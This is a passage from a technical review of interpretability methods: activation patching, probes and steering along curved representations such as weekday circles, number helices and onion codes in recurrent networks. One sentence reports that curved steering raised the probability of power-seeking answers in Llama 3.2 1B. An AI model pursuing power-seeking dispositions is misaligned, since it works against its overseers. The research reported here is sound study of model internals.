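Probes would have given the same misleading impression as the patches. Csordás and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the whole sequence from the final hidden state, and these got 1% of sequences right in both the 48-unit and 64-unit networks. Ordinary non-linear probes, which were small feed-forward networks (MLPs), got 2% and 4% right, respectively. In the 1,024-unit networks, both kinds of probe got at least 99% right.

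A probe designed for the onion code classifies the token stored with the largest magnitude, subtracts it at the appropriate scale, and repeats. This probe scored 92% at 48 units and 97% at 64, while a recurrent probe that didn't receive its own outputs scored only 10% and 25%.

Csordás and colleagues conclude that a decoder without autoregressive input cannot decode an onion representation. This is probably too strong, because their own probe consists of at most nine rounds of classifying and subtracting, and a deep enough feed-forward network could carry out the same steps in one pass. Still, a researcher using a standard linear probe or patch on the 64-unit networks would have found no sign of the tokens.

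### Did the failed patches leave the manifold?

Csordás and colleagues did not measure how far their patched activations were from natural ones. Because the tokens are independent, every target sequence is one the network could have received as input, which rules out one common source of unnatural activations. But a patch can still produce a different activation from the one the network would compute for that sequence.

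In the one-unit example, the patch returns either the base's state or the source's, so it fails without leaving the natural activations, as it does with the four seasons.

A slightly larger example gives the opposite result, an off-manifold activation. It has two units, with A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), and the same scales of 1 and 0.4, so AB is (1, 0.4) and BA is (0.4, 1). Copying the first coordinate from BA into AB gives (0.4, 0.4), where A and B tie. These coordinates add up to 0.8, while those of every natural state add up to 1.4. Since the patch fails in both examples, we can't tell from the near-zero scores alone which kind of failure happened in the trained networks.

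The onion code is also not a smooth curve, unlike a circle or a spiral. With a third token at scale 0.16, the one-unit states for sequences that begin with A are 1.56 for AAA, 1.24 for AAB, 0.76 for ABA and 0.44 for ABB. The first token determines the half of the line, the second a cluster within that half, and the third a point within the cluster. Patching a larger subspace solved the problem on the seven-day circle, but here it just copies more of the other tokens.

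So the 64-unit networks are strong evidence that a network can store and use a variable even when the variable's patching score is near zero, but they are not evidence that off-manifold activations caused the low score.

### In what sense the code is non-linear

Csordás and colleagues present the onion code as a counterexample to the strong linear representation hypothesis, because no position has a direction or subspace of its own. In their 2025 account of computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues call the code "patently non-linear" and point out that both occurrences of a repeated token lie on a single line. Contrary to Anthropic's account, scaling a feature in this code changes more than its intensity. In the example with scales 1 and 0.4, making the second token's contribution 2.5 times larger would move that token to the first position.

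But the hidden state is still a weighted sum of token vectors, which looks quite linear. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, describe a more general form of such sums, called the tensor product representation. In this form, a network combines each item (here, a token) with its role (here, a position) and adds up the results. They trained recurrent networks with 256 units to copy or reverse six-token sequences, then replaced the hidden states with approximations of this form. The decoders gave the correct output 99.97% of the time on average, even though linear probes could not recover every position in the GRUs. A code with a separate subspace for each position also has this form, so the result doesn't test the onion idea itself.

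Both descriptions can be right, because in the idealised onion code, building the hidden state takes only scaling and adding, while reading it takes a sequence of decisions. Each decision depends on the one before, and a linear patch can't isolate a single one.

### Magnitude codes in later work

The onion code suits a memory that the network reads in a fixed order. It does not allow direct access to, say, the fifth token, and Csordás and colleagues doubted that it would be useful for more complex tasks.

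Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, found a related code in a network that repeats English words one speech sound at a time. The network is an LSTM, another kind of gated recurrent network, with 128 units. The vector that a given sound adds to the state gets smaller at later positions, as in an onion code, but it also turns, until the vectors for distant positions are nearly at right angles. Momeni and colleagues therefore added a rotation to the scale-based intervention. For edits that should turn a real word into a made-up one, the accuracies were:

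| Intervention | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear patch, single positions | 0.000 |
| Linear patch, adjacent pairs | 0.173 |
| Scale only | 0.631 |
| Scale and rotation | 0.723 |

Momeni and colleagues conclude from the failure of single-position patches that positions do not have separate subspaces. However, when they tested edits from one real word to another, single-position patches scored 0.568 and pair patches 0.704. The network was the same, so a score of zero can depend heavily on which targets the researcher chooses. They also studied only one trained network and did not report a control like the blank-token GRUs.

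The best intervention's accuracy also depended on the choice of target. It rose from 0.722 to 0.866 when Momeni and colleagues excluded targets containing a run of three sounds that never occurs in the training words. The unedited network could repeat all the targets, so the sequences were not too hard for it. Perhaps the edits for unusual sequences put the state in a region that the decoder handles badly, but they did not measure how far the edited states were from natural activations either.

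They also analysed recordings from human auditory cortex and found that the change in response from one sound to the next was smaller later in a word. This evidence is only correlational, and they had too few repetitions of each sound to test for rotation.

Csordás and colleagues suspected that transformers, the networks behind most language models, might learn similar codes because large models have to fit many features into relatively few dimensions, but they did not test this. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that some transformer components store a token's position as a point along a smooth two-dimensional curve, and that position is only weakly related to magnitude. This code represents only position, not a memorised sequence. As of August 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language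 model in which anyone had found a causal variable with a non-linear representation.

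## Patching the weekday and month circles in language models

Weekdays and months are the best-known curved representations in pretrained language models. Engels and colleagues found that they lie on circles, then tested whether Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use those circles to answer questions about dates. The circle was the whole activation in the idealised seven-day example, but in these models it lies in a two-dimensional plane within a 4,096-dimensional activation space. A researcher therefore has to find that plane and decide what to do with the rest of the activation.

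The prompts were "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is" and "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is". Every combination of starting day and duration gives 49 weekday prompts, and the months give 144. An answer counted as correct if the right day or month had the highest logit of all the days or months. (A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities.)

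| Model | Weekdays correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

Guessing would get about 7 answers right on the weekday task and 12 on the month task, so GPT-2 can't do either, even though it has clear circles for days and months. Finding a circle therefore doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

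### Replacing one day with another

The patch acts on the token that names the day. At each layer, Engels and colleagues collected the activations at this token and reduced them to five principal components, the five perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. They then fitted a linear probe that maps these five numbers to the day's ideal position on a circle of radius 1. To change Monday to Thursday, they set the probe's reading to Thursday's position and everything else to its average over the task's prompts:

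h' = h̄ + WᵀP⁺(c_new − PWh̄)

Here h̄ is the average activation, W extracts the five components, P is the probe, and c_new is the new day's point on the circle. The pseudoinverse P⁺ converts a change in the probe's output into the smallest change in the five components that produces it. Applying the probe to h' gives exactly c_new.

Unlike a linear patch, this method takes only the name of the new day from the source and discards the rest of the base activation. h' therefore depends only on the new day, and every weekday patch at a given layer inserts one of seven vectors. The method uses averaging because a model may store the day in several places, and a leftover copy of the old day could counteract the patch.

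Engels and colleagues patched each of the 49 weekday prompts with each of the six other days (294 patches) and each of the 144 month prompts with each of the eleven other months (1,584 patches). They measured the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the new one, so a negative value means the new answer has the higher logit. At every layer they compared the circle patch with three alternatives: swapping the five components and keeping the rest of the base activation, swapping the whole activation, and inserting the task average, which erases the day or month without supplying another.

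In the early layers of both models, the circle patch had almost the same effect as the whole-vector patch, and it usually did better than swapping five components. The evidence was stronger for weekdays than for months. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token and no longer use it at its original position.

Changing the circle's two dimensions works better than changing five dimensions that contain them, probably because the circle patch also averages the remaining dimensions. The averaging removes the old day from the rest of the activation, while the five-component patch leaves it in place outside those five components. None of the three alternatives swaps five components and averages the rest, so we can't tell how much of the circle patch's advantage comes from the circle.

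The averaging also makes even the on-circle patches partly unnatural. The average activations for the seven days generally span six dimensions, and the circle uses only two of them, so the patch combines Thursday's point on the circle with the average over all seven days in the other four. The duration comes before the day in the prompt, so the activation at the day's token also varies with the duration, and the patch replaces this variation with an average that no single prompt has. The patched activation is therefore on the circle but off the manifold. The patch still did nearly as well as the whole-vector patch, so most of this displacement was probably in directions that have little effect on the later layers' output.

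The patching experiments included prompts that the models get wrong (18 of the 49 weekday prompts for Mistral and 20 for Llama). On these prompts, even replacing the day perfectly may not produce the right answer. Comparing the effect with that of the whole-vector patch is therefore more informative than considering its size alone.

### Finding the right plane

The plane can also be chosen with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large dictionary. Engels and colleagues had trained one on layer 8 of Mistral with over a billion tokens of general text, and a cluster of its directions contained the weekday circle. Patching in this plane at layer 8 gave an average logit difference of −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the probe fitted to the task's own prompts. The autoencoder's plane worked nearly as well even though it was found without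 the task, which makes it less likely that the probe had overfitted to its 49 prompts.

They then used both layer-8 planes to patch layer 6. The plane from the autoencoder still worked, with a logit difference of −2.32, but the plane from the task's prompts gave 0.029, so on average the model favoured neither answer. The autoencoder patch changed the answer, so Mistral does use the day at layer 6. A researcher with only the plane from the prompts would have seen the patch fail because that plane came from two layers later, even though the model represents and uses the day.

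Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, used almost the same month prompts but patched with shifts instead of a circle. Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered 95%, 85% and 70% of the prompts correctly. Each shift added the difference between two months' average activations. Shifts at the month's token moved the prediction towards the new answer throughout roughly the first two-thirds of the layers. In the last third, only shifts at the final token had much effect.

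Each of these shifts goes straight from one month's average to another's, so it would work just as well if the twelve averages were scattered at random. Swapping one month for another shows that the model reads the month at that token, but it gives little evidence about whether the circle's shape matters. To test that, Engels and colleagues had to insert points that don't correspond to any day of the week.

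### Sweeping the radius

In Mistral's layer 5, Engels and colleagues moved the inserted point over a grid with radii from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1 and 100 angles, and recorded which day had the highest logit at each position. The circle's natural radius is about 1, so the grid included points both inside and outside it. The day with the highest logit depended mainly on the angle. They concluded that Mistral encodes the day in the angle, as the seven-day example does by construction.

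So some points well off the circle still give sensible answers in a real language model too. Gupta and colleagues found something similar at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They measured how strongly small changes to the weekday activation affected a late layer, and found regions of low sensitivity running outwards from each day like spokes, beyond the circle itself. (Whether the points between neighbouring days mean anything is a separate question.)

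The sweep recorded only the top answer, so it would miss any effect of the radius on the model's confidence. Another experiment provides some evidence of such an effect. Gupta and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", and examined layer 28 at the final full stop. The average radius was 21–27% smaller when the two days were described as equally likely than when the sentence specified one day. The sweep used a different model, layer and position, but this result suggests that a patch to radius 1 may sometimes change the model's certainty as well as the day it represents.

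### Helices for numbers

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, applied a similar method to numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which the models got right 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the time. They proposed that each number a lies on a generalised helix, with one straight direction and a circle for each of several periods T:

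a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

This makes nine functions of a. The circle with period 2 separates odd from even, and the one with period 10 gives the units digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the activation at a's token as a weighted sum of the nine functions. To test the fit, they ran the model on a different sum, a′ + b, replaced the activation for a′ with the helix's prediction for a, and measured how much the logit for a + b rose. They averaged the increase over 100 pairs of prompts that the model answers correctly.

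The table gives the results for GPT-J at each method's best layer. The second column shows how much inserting the whole real activation raised the logit, and the columns after it show each method's effect as a percentage of that rise. "Components" means the first nine principal components of the real activation, "circles" means the helix without its straight direction, and "polynomial" means a fit with powers of *a* up to the ninth.

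| Task | Whole activation (rise in logit) | Helix | Circles | Components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| Remainder of a divided by 2 | 0.98 | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

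For addition, the helix outperforms the same number of principal components by 12 percentage points. This is impressive because the helix's shape was fixed in advance, while the components come from the real activation and can take any shape.

A fit with nine functions might succeed on almost anything, just as DAS can succeed on random networks if it is flexible enough. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked this by fitting a helix to the numbers in a randomised order, and that helix had no causal effect. When they fitted the helix on 80% of the numbers and patched with the other 20%, it still outperformed the principal components. Removing the helix's dimensions from the activation hurt addition about as much as removing the whole activation.

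The helix did worse than principal components on division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and solving for x. The gap was small for solving for x but large for multiplication. A polynomial with no periodic terms did exactly as well as the helix on division. Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that the models' representations of numbers may have further structure that the helix leaves out. So a patch with the same curve in the same model can look nearly complete on one task and clearly incomplete on another.

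They also proposed that the models add using what they call the Clock algorithm, which combines the angles for a and b to get the angle for a + b, like turning the hand of a clock. However, they could not isolate the step that combines the angles. The helix for a + b also fitted Llama 3.1 8B less well than the other two models, and they suspected that Llama uses additional methods.

### Adding months in base 10

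*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. The paper tested whether the model instead adds months like hours on a clock, which would be natural because the twelve months already form a circle. Engels and colleagues had found a circle for the answer in Mistral's late layers and suggested that Mistral might use trigonometry to compute it.

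The model's mistakes also suggest this. Feucht and colleagues asked about durations of up to two full cycles. Llama answered every month question correctly when the sum stayed within the year, as in three months after June, but its accuracy fell to 55% when the sum went past December. If the model were going round a circle, four months after November would be no harder than four months after January. Some of the drop comes from very long durations, but accuracy was still only 68% for sums between one and two years.

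They next used DAS to find where the addition happens. They trained it separately for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums, using prompts the model answers correctly. The crucial step was at the last token of the prompt, in the feed-forward block (MLP) of layer 18. Just before this block, swapping an eight-dimensional subspace changed the starting month with an interchange accuracy of 93%, and swapping another changed the duration with 98%. Just after it, the accuracy for the starting month dropped by about 80 percentage points, and a subspace for the answer month reached 85%. The results were similar for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums, although DAS separated the two inputs less well for ordinary sums, at a little over 60%.

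Feucht and colleagues also looked for circles with the kind of probe that Engels and colleagues used. They found circles at the month's own token across the layers, but at the last token they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. Not finding one earlier is, on its own, fairly weak evidence that none exists there, because a probe on the top five components can miss a circle. In Mistral, for example, Engels and colleagues found the answer circle only after subtracting the effects of the starting day and the duration.

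The patches between tasks are much stronger evidence. If the model turns months into numbers, then the internal result of "6+8=" should work in a month question, and vice versa. Feucht and colleagues combined the answer subspaces for the two tasks and swapped the result between prompts:

- Patching from "6+8=" into a month question should produce February, whatever the question was. At layer 18, patches from sums into months, weekdays and hours gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time. For months, the accuracy was close to the model's ordinary accuracy on the same range of sums.
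- Patching from "six months after August" into a sum should produce 14. This worked more than 60% of the time if we also count answers that were too high by exactly 100, and the patch never made the model answer with a month.

The patch into sums tests whether the patched activation carries the sum itself or only a position on a twelve-month circle, which the model's ordinary answers can't show. Sums of 3 and 15 both mean March, so a patch that carried only the position on the circle would give the same result for both, but the patches gave different numbers. Feucht and colleagues also recovered the correct sum in 63% of patches from questions the model had answered wrongly, such as twenty months after October, where the sum is 30. In those cases the model had apparently added correctly and then failed to convert the sum to a month.

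These patched activations are hardly natural, because they combine part of a month question with part of a sum. This may be why some answers were too high by 100. Month questions never need the hundreds digit, so the patch may not specify whether the answer is 14 or 114. But DAS was trained only on swaps within a task, so it could not have learned a subspace that just happens to make swaps between tasks work. An accidental pathway would also have to produce the right number for many different sums, which seems unlikely.

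### Circles of the wrong period

The computation does use circles, but their periods are those of decimal numbers. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on ordinary sums and found circles with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, much like the helix of Kantamneni and Tegmark. With the same probes, they found circles with these periods in the activations for months, weekdays and hours.

The two kinds of circle group the sums differently. On a twelve-month circle, 2 and 14 are the same point. The circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 instead put 4 and 14 at the same point, although 4 means April and 14 means February. Only the circle with period 20 separates them, by putting them on opposite sides.

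To test whether these circles affect the model's predictions, Feucht and colleagues changed the angles on them to match a new sum and kept the rest of the activation. On average this moved the predictions to the right month, but they had to set the radius to ten times its natural value, which puts the activation far off the manifold. The results also varied a lot between prompts. Steering mostly worked for "seven months after January" and largely failed for "three months after January". This experiment is weaker evidence for the base-10 account than the patches between tasks.

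Removing neurons gave clearer results. Feucht and colleagues chose 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that block's neurons, because they write strongly to the answer subspace for ordinary sums. These neurons fall into groups that fire with the same six periods. The table shows accuracy when the researchers set these 28 neurons to zero and when they instead zeroed all the others in the block. For the three cyclic tasks, it covers durations of up to one cycle.

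| Task | Intact | Without the 28 | With only the 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% |
| Ordinary sums | 95% | 24% | 86% |

The neurons were chosen using ordinary sums, but removing them more than halved accuracy on months. Removing the other 99.8% of the block lowered accuracy by only three percentage points.

Weekdays fit the account less well. To predict the results of the patches, Feucht and colleagues had to number the days from Monday = 5, while steering worked best with Saturday = 0. They chose both numberings after looking at the results and acknowledge that they don't understand how the model numbers the days. The neuron results still suggest that the model uses the same addition mechanism for weekdays.

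### When a failed patch is a true negative

A researcher who had seen the month circle at the month's own token might try to patch the same kind of circle at the last token in layer 18. The patch would probably fail, and the researcher could correctly conclude that the model doesn't use a twelve-month circle for this step. In the seven-day example, a failed patch was misleading because the network did use the circle and the patch had cut through it. Even here, it would be wrong to conclude that the answer month is missing from the last token, because DAS could change it there in 85% of cases.

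The results of Engels and colleagues are compatible with this. Their patches changed the day at its own token in early layers, where Feucht and colleagues also found circles. The later layers could use the position on that circle simply as a label for the month and pass it on as a number. The patches don't support the further claim that the model adds by going round the circle in its input.

Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions that count forwards, and they did not work out how the model converts 14 to February. Mistral could still add days by rotation. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that models can learn similar representations of numbers but fundamentally different functional structures, so the circles in Mistral don't show whether it uses rotation.

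A curve can be a poor target for patching even when a model was trained to produce it. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model so that its activations for the character count formed a cleaner helix, and the model became better at breaking lines. But when they copied just the helix part of these activations into the original model, its error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9. Copying a low-dimensional subspace, or activations from later layers, recovered much more of the improvement, so most of it was stored outside the helix.

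## Straight paths and curved paths between concepts

In the weekday and month experiments, researchers patched the activation to one chosen point and checked the model's answer there. Wurgaft and colleagues instead moved the activation from one concept to another in 50 steps, once along a straight line and once along a curve, and recorded the output at every step. This tested the points between the concepts, which swapping one day for another skips.

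### Fitting a curve to activations and a curve to outputs

They gave Llama 3.1 8B four kinds of question whose possible answers have an order.

| Task | Example | Prompts | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | What day is two days after Monday? | 49 | 7 |
| Months | What month is four months after January? | 84 | 12 |
| Letters | Which letter comes two after M? | 48 | 24 |
| Ages | Alice is 7 and Bob is 5 years older. How old is Bob? | 909 | 91 |

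They took the activation at the last token of the prompt in layer 28 of 32. This late in the model, it represents the answer (Wednesday) rather than the day named in the question (Monday). They reduced the activations to 64 principal components and averaged them for each correct answer, which gives seven averages for weekdays and 91 for ages. They then fitted a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of short cubic pieces, that passes exactly through every average. The curve closes into a loop for weekdays and months and stays open for letters and ages.

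They also fitted a curve to the model's outputs. For each prompt, they recorded the probability of every answer, plus one "other" category for all remaining tokens, and again averaged by correct answer. Before fitting the curve, they took the square root of each probability. The squares of these roots add to 1, so every output becomes a point on a sphere of radius 1, where ordinary distance sensibly measures how much two outputs differ. They kept the curve on the sphere so that each point on it converts back into valid probabilities.

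The output curve for weekdays is a loop too. When the model answers Friday, it puts most of the remaining probability on Thursday and Saturday, so neighbouring days have similar outputs.

Distances along the activation curve correlated closely with distances along the output curve, at 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months and 0.999 for both letters and ages. Straight-line distances between activations correlated less well with distances along the output curve, at 0.89 for weekdays, 0.53 for months, 0.71 for letters and 0.36 for ages. These are only correlations, so Wurgaft and colleagues then intervened on the model.

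### Fifty steps from one concept to another

Both paths start at the average activation for one answer, h₀, and end at the average for another, h₁. The straight path is

π(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + th₁

with t going from 0 to 1. The curved path takes equal steps in position along the spline and converts each position back into an activation. At each of the 50 points, Wurgaft and colleagues inserted the activation into 16 different prompts and let the model finish. They did this for all 42 ordered pairs of weekdays and for up to 50 pairs in each of the other tasks.

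To measure how natural the outputs were, they used the Bhattacharyya distance between two sets of probabilities, p and q:

d(p, q) = −log Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ)

This is zero when p and q are identical and grows as they overlap less. The energy of a path is the distance from each steered output pₖ to the nearest point q on the output curve, added up over the 50 points:

E = Σₖ min_q d(pₖ, q)

A low energy means that the outputs stayed close to the curve through the model's ordinary outputs.

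| Task | Energy, straight path | Energy, curved path | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 2.7 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 3.0 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 2.9 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 2.6 |

The curved path was more natural in every task, by similar factors. The absolute energies are harder to interpret. If a steered output matches a natural one except that half its probability has moved to unrelated tokens, its distance is −log √0.5, or about 0.35. For weekdays, the straight path has as much energy as fewer than three such points out of 50, and the curved path has as much as one. For ages, the straight path has as much as 39 such points and the curved path as much as 15. The curved path is an improvement for ages, but its outputs are still far from the average natural ones. Some of that distance may not come from steering, since single prompts also differ from the average.

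The outputs also differ between the two paths. On the curve from Monday to Thursday, the probability moves steadily from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. On straight paths it jumps between concepts that aren't neighbours, which Wurgaft and colleagues call "teleportation". Near the middle of some straight paths, unrelated tokens together had more probability than any single concept. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a plain-language account of the weekday results, notes that the predicted tokens there aren't days of the week. A possible reason is that every day gets a low score near the centre of the seven-day circle, so other words can score higher.

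The straight and curved paths have the same endpoints, so linear patching fails between those endpoints. A researcher who inserted only the average activation for Thursday, which is an endpoint of both paths, would have no reason to prefer one path to the other.

Wurgaft and colleagues also worked backwards from the outputs. They chose 20 points along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce them, starting from the straight line. The search moved the path towards the activation curve. They scored the match with an R²:

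| Task | Path found from the outputs | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.47 | 0.24 |

A perfect match would be surprising, because many activations can lead to the same output. The search used no information about the fitted activation curve except its endpoints and the components it lies in, so the match, though imperfect, is good evidence that the bend affects the later layers and isn't just an artifact of the plot.

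The approach also works on surfaces. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned unrelated words to the points of a 5-by-5 grid and gave the model a 2,048-word random walk on the grid, from which it can learn which words are neighbours. They then fitted a surface to the model's activations. Moving along one direction of the surface changed the model's row on the grid and left the column nearly unchanged, and moving along the other did the reverse. Along straight paths, the model's position jumped around the grid, as it had between days.

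### A blurred car

The effect is easiest to see in a network that produces pictures. Mountain Car is a control problem in which a car must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to leave a valley. Wurgaft and colleagues trained a recurrent network to predict the next video frame from the current frame and the driver's action. An encoder turns each frame into an activation with 64 entries, and a decoder turns the network's state back into a picture.

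They grouped the activations by the car's position, fitted a curve through the group averages, and moved from position −0.4 to 0.4, near the goal, in 20 steps. Along the curve, the predicted frames show the car driving smoothly up the hill. Along the straight line, the car is blurred or its position is ambiguous, and then it jumps to the end.

The activations for the car's positions lie on a curve that folds back on itself, and the network gives similar activations to frames at the far wall and frames at the goal. A straight line between the activations for two positions can therefore leave the curve, even though a linear probe predicts position from the activation with an R² of about 0.95.

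Wurgaft and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between distances along the activation curve and distances along an output curve for this network, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances. Some of this agreement was built in, which makes the evidence weaker than it sounds, because they calculated the "output" from how close an activation lies to points on the fitted activation curve, not from the predicted frames. The blurred frames do come from the network itself, but they illustrate only one pair of positions.

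### Setting the curvature by hand

Nobody can change only the curvature of a representation in a trained network, but Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) did this with artificial data in *Curveball Steering*. They placed two classes of points on separate patches of a sphere, mapped the sphere into a 512-dimensional space, and added a little noise. They varied κ from 0.1 to 20 and set the radius to 10/κ, so a larger κ gave a smaller and more sharply curved sphere.

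They then moved points from one class towards the other in two ways. The first method shifts each point in a straight line along the difference between the class means. The second, which they call Curveball steering, maps each point into a space of polynomial combinations of its coordinates, takes a straight step there, and maps the result back, which produces a curved path in the original space. They measured how far the moved points were from the centre of the target class and from the nearest original data.

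The two methods performed similarly below a κ of about 2. Above about 8, the shift pushed points far away from the data, while the curved method remained stable. Above 10, the curved method's points were about a third as far from the data as the shift's.

A calculation for a sphere gives the same trend. A step of length 1 along the tangent from a point on a sphere of radius r ends √(r² + 1) − r away from the surface.

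| κ | Radius | Distance from the surface |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 1.25 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.62 |

At the lowest curvature, the error is smaller than the noise of 0.01 that Raval and colleagues added. This is why a shift can work well on a curved representation if the step is short enough.

However, the experiment doesn't fully separate curvature from size. The sphere is 200 times smaller at κ = 20 than at κ = 0.1, but the range of step strengths stayed the same. A fixed step would also overshoot a flat cluster much more easily if the cluster shrank by a factor of 200. A cleaner test would scale the steps with the data. No network processes these points, so the experiment measures how far a shift moves points off the manifold, not whether that changes an output.

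Results in real language models were mixed. On Llama 3.2 1B, the curved method raised the probability of power-seeking answers by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for the shift, but the shift was much better at making the model humorous or rude. The representations of those traits may be less curved, or polynomials may fit them badly.

### The part of the activation that a path leaves behind

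A path through 64 components doesn't specify the whole activation, which has 4,096 entries in Llama 3.1 8B. The researcher has to decide what to do with the rest. One option is to keep it from the base:

h' = (I − P)h_base + Pπ(t)

This is a linear patch whose source is the point on the path, so it may combine even a point exactly on the curve with a remainder that never occurs with that point.

Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, showed how much this can matter. They repeated the four tasks with an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B and a larger set of prompts, including 21 phrasings of each of the 49 weekday questions. Their straight and curved paths both kept the base's remainder. They compared these with a method of their own, which learns a measure of distance from the model's outputs, finds the shortest path by that measure, and replaces the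 entire activation. The results for weekdays were:

| | Straight, 64 components | Curved, 64 components | Learned path, whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.1014 | 0.1011 | 0.0085 |
| Points where the top token is a weekday | 4% | 5% | 100% |
| Pairs where the target is the top token at the end | 29% | 29% | 76% |

The prompts and energy scale differ from those of Wurgaft and colleagues, so we can compare the columns with each other but not with the earlier energies. The curved path no longer has an advantage, and for months and ages its energy was slightly higher than the straight path's. Neither 64-component path produced a weekday as the top token more than about 5% of the time. Even at the end, where the 64 components exactly match the target's average, the target was the top token for only 29% of pairs.

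It isn't clear that the learned path succeeds because of its shape. Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unequal, because only their method replaces the whole activation, and they list a straight path through all 4,096 dimensions as a control still to be run. There are also hints that the shape isn't the main cause. The search for the learned path starts from the straight line, and on the ages task the path visited only 14% of the ages between its endpoints, which looks more like jumping than following a curve.

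The same problem may affect the original results. According to the appendix to the paper by Wurgaft and colleagues, their curved path replaced only the 64 components and kept the prompt's remainder, while their straight path replaced the entire activation. The two paths therefore have the same average endpoints, but the vectors put into the model could differ in the remainder.

For weekdays and letters, keeping the remainder probably had the same effect as replacing it. Any n points lie in a flat space of at most n − 1 dimensions, so the 49 weekday prompts span at most 48 dimensions and the 48 letter prompts at most 47. If Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the components to these prompts alone, 64 components capture all the variation, and the remainder is the same for every prompt. The 84 month prompts and 909 age prompts can vary in more than 64 dimensions, so those comparisons mix the effect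 of the path's shape with the effect of how the remainder is treated.

The curve's advantage was 2.7 and 2.9 for the two tasks without this confound and 3.0 and 2.6 for the two with it, so the remainder probably explains little of the result. It does explain how the two papers can disagree, because the same number of components can capture everything in 49 short prompts and miss a great deal in 1,029 paraphrases.

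### Seven states or a continuous ring

Wurgaft and colleagues argue that the curve reflects how the model organises the days. In October 2026, Gupta and colleagues challenged one assumption behind this argument, that points on the curve between two days have a meaning within the model.

They fitted the same kind of spline, but moved the activation at the weekday's own token in layer 2, in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." Equal steps around the ring now had very unequal effects, with the output and the late activations barely changing near each day and changing rapidly between days. The change was much smoother when they moved the activation in layer 28. They found the same contrast with the arithmetic questions that Wurgaft and colleagues had used, so the choice of sentences doesn't explain it.

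Gupta and colleagues suggest that layer 28 gives smooth results because it is close to the output. With only a few layers left, the model converts the activation into scores fairly directly, so a smooth path through the activations gives a smooth path through the outputs. After layer 2, the model has many more layers in which to round an in-between point to the nearest day. This explanation seems right, and it limits what the smooth transitions can show. But the two experiments also concern different variables, since the token in layer 2 holds the day in the question and the last token in layer 28 holds the answer, and one variable could be more continuous than the other.

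If the arcs between days represent something, some inputs should produce activations there. Time of day is a candidate, because late on Tuesday is close to Wednesday. Engels and colleagues had found that phrases such as "early morning" move the activation slightly towards the previous day, and Gupta and colleagues reproduced this with sentences that give a clock time and a day. However, the largest movement was 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are at least 44 degrees apart, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", moved the activation by similar amounts. Almost all of the variation between hours (99.8%) was outside the plane of the weekday ring.

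They then tested whether the model uses the small part inside the plane. They gave it sentences that stop just before a time, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", and computed the average hour it predicted. If the ring represented time continuously, moving halfway to the next day should change the prediction by about 12 hours. It changed by less than 0.02 hours (about a minute). Pushing the activation equally far in an off-ring direction, which they found by comparing late times with early ones, moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. So the model does represent the time of day at this token, but along a different direction.

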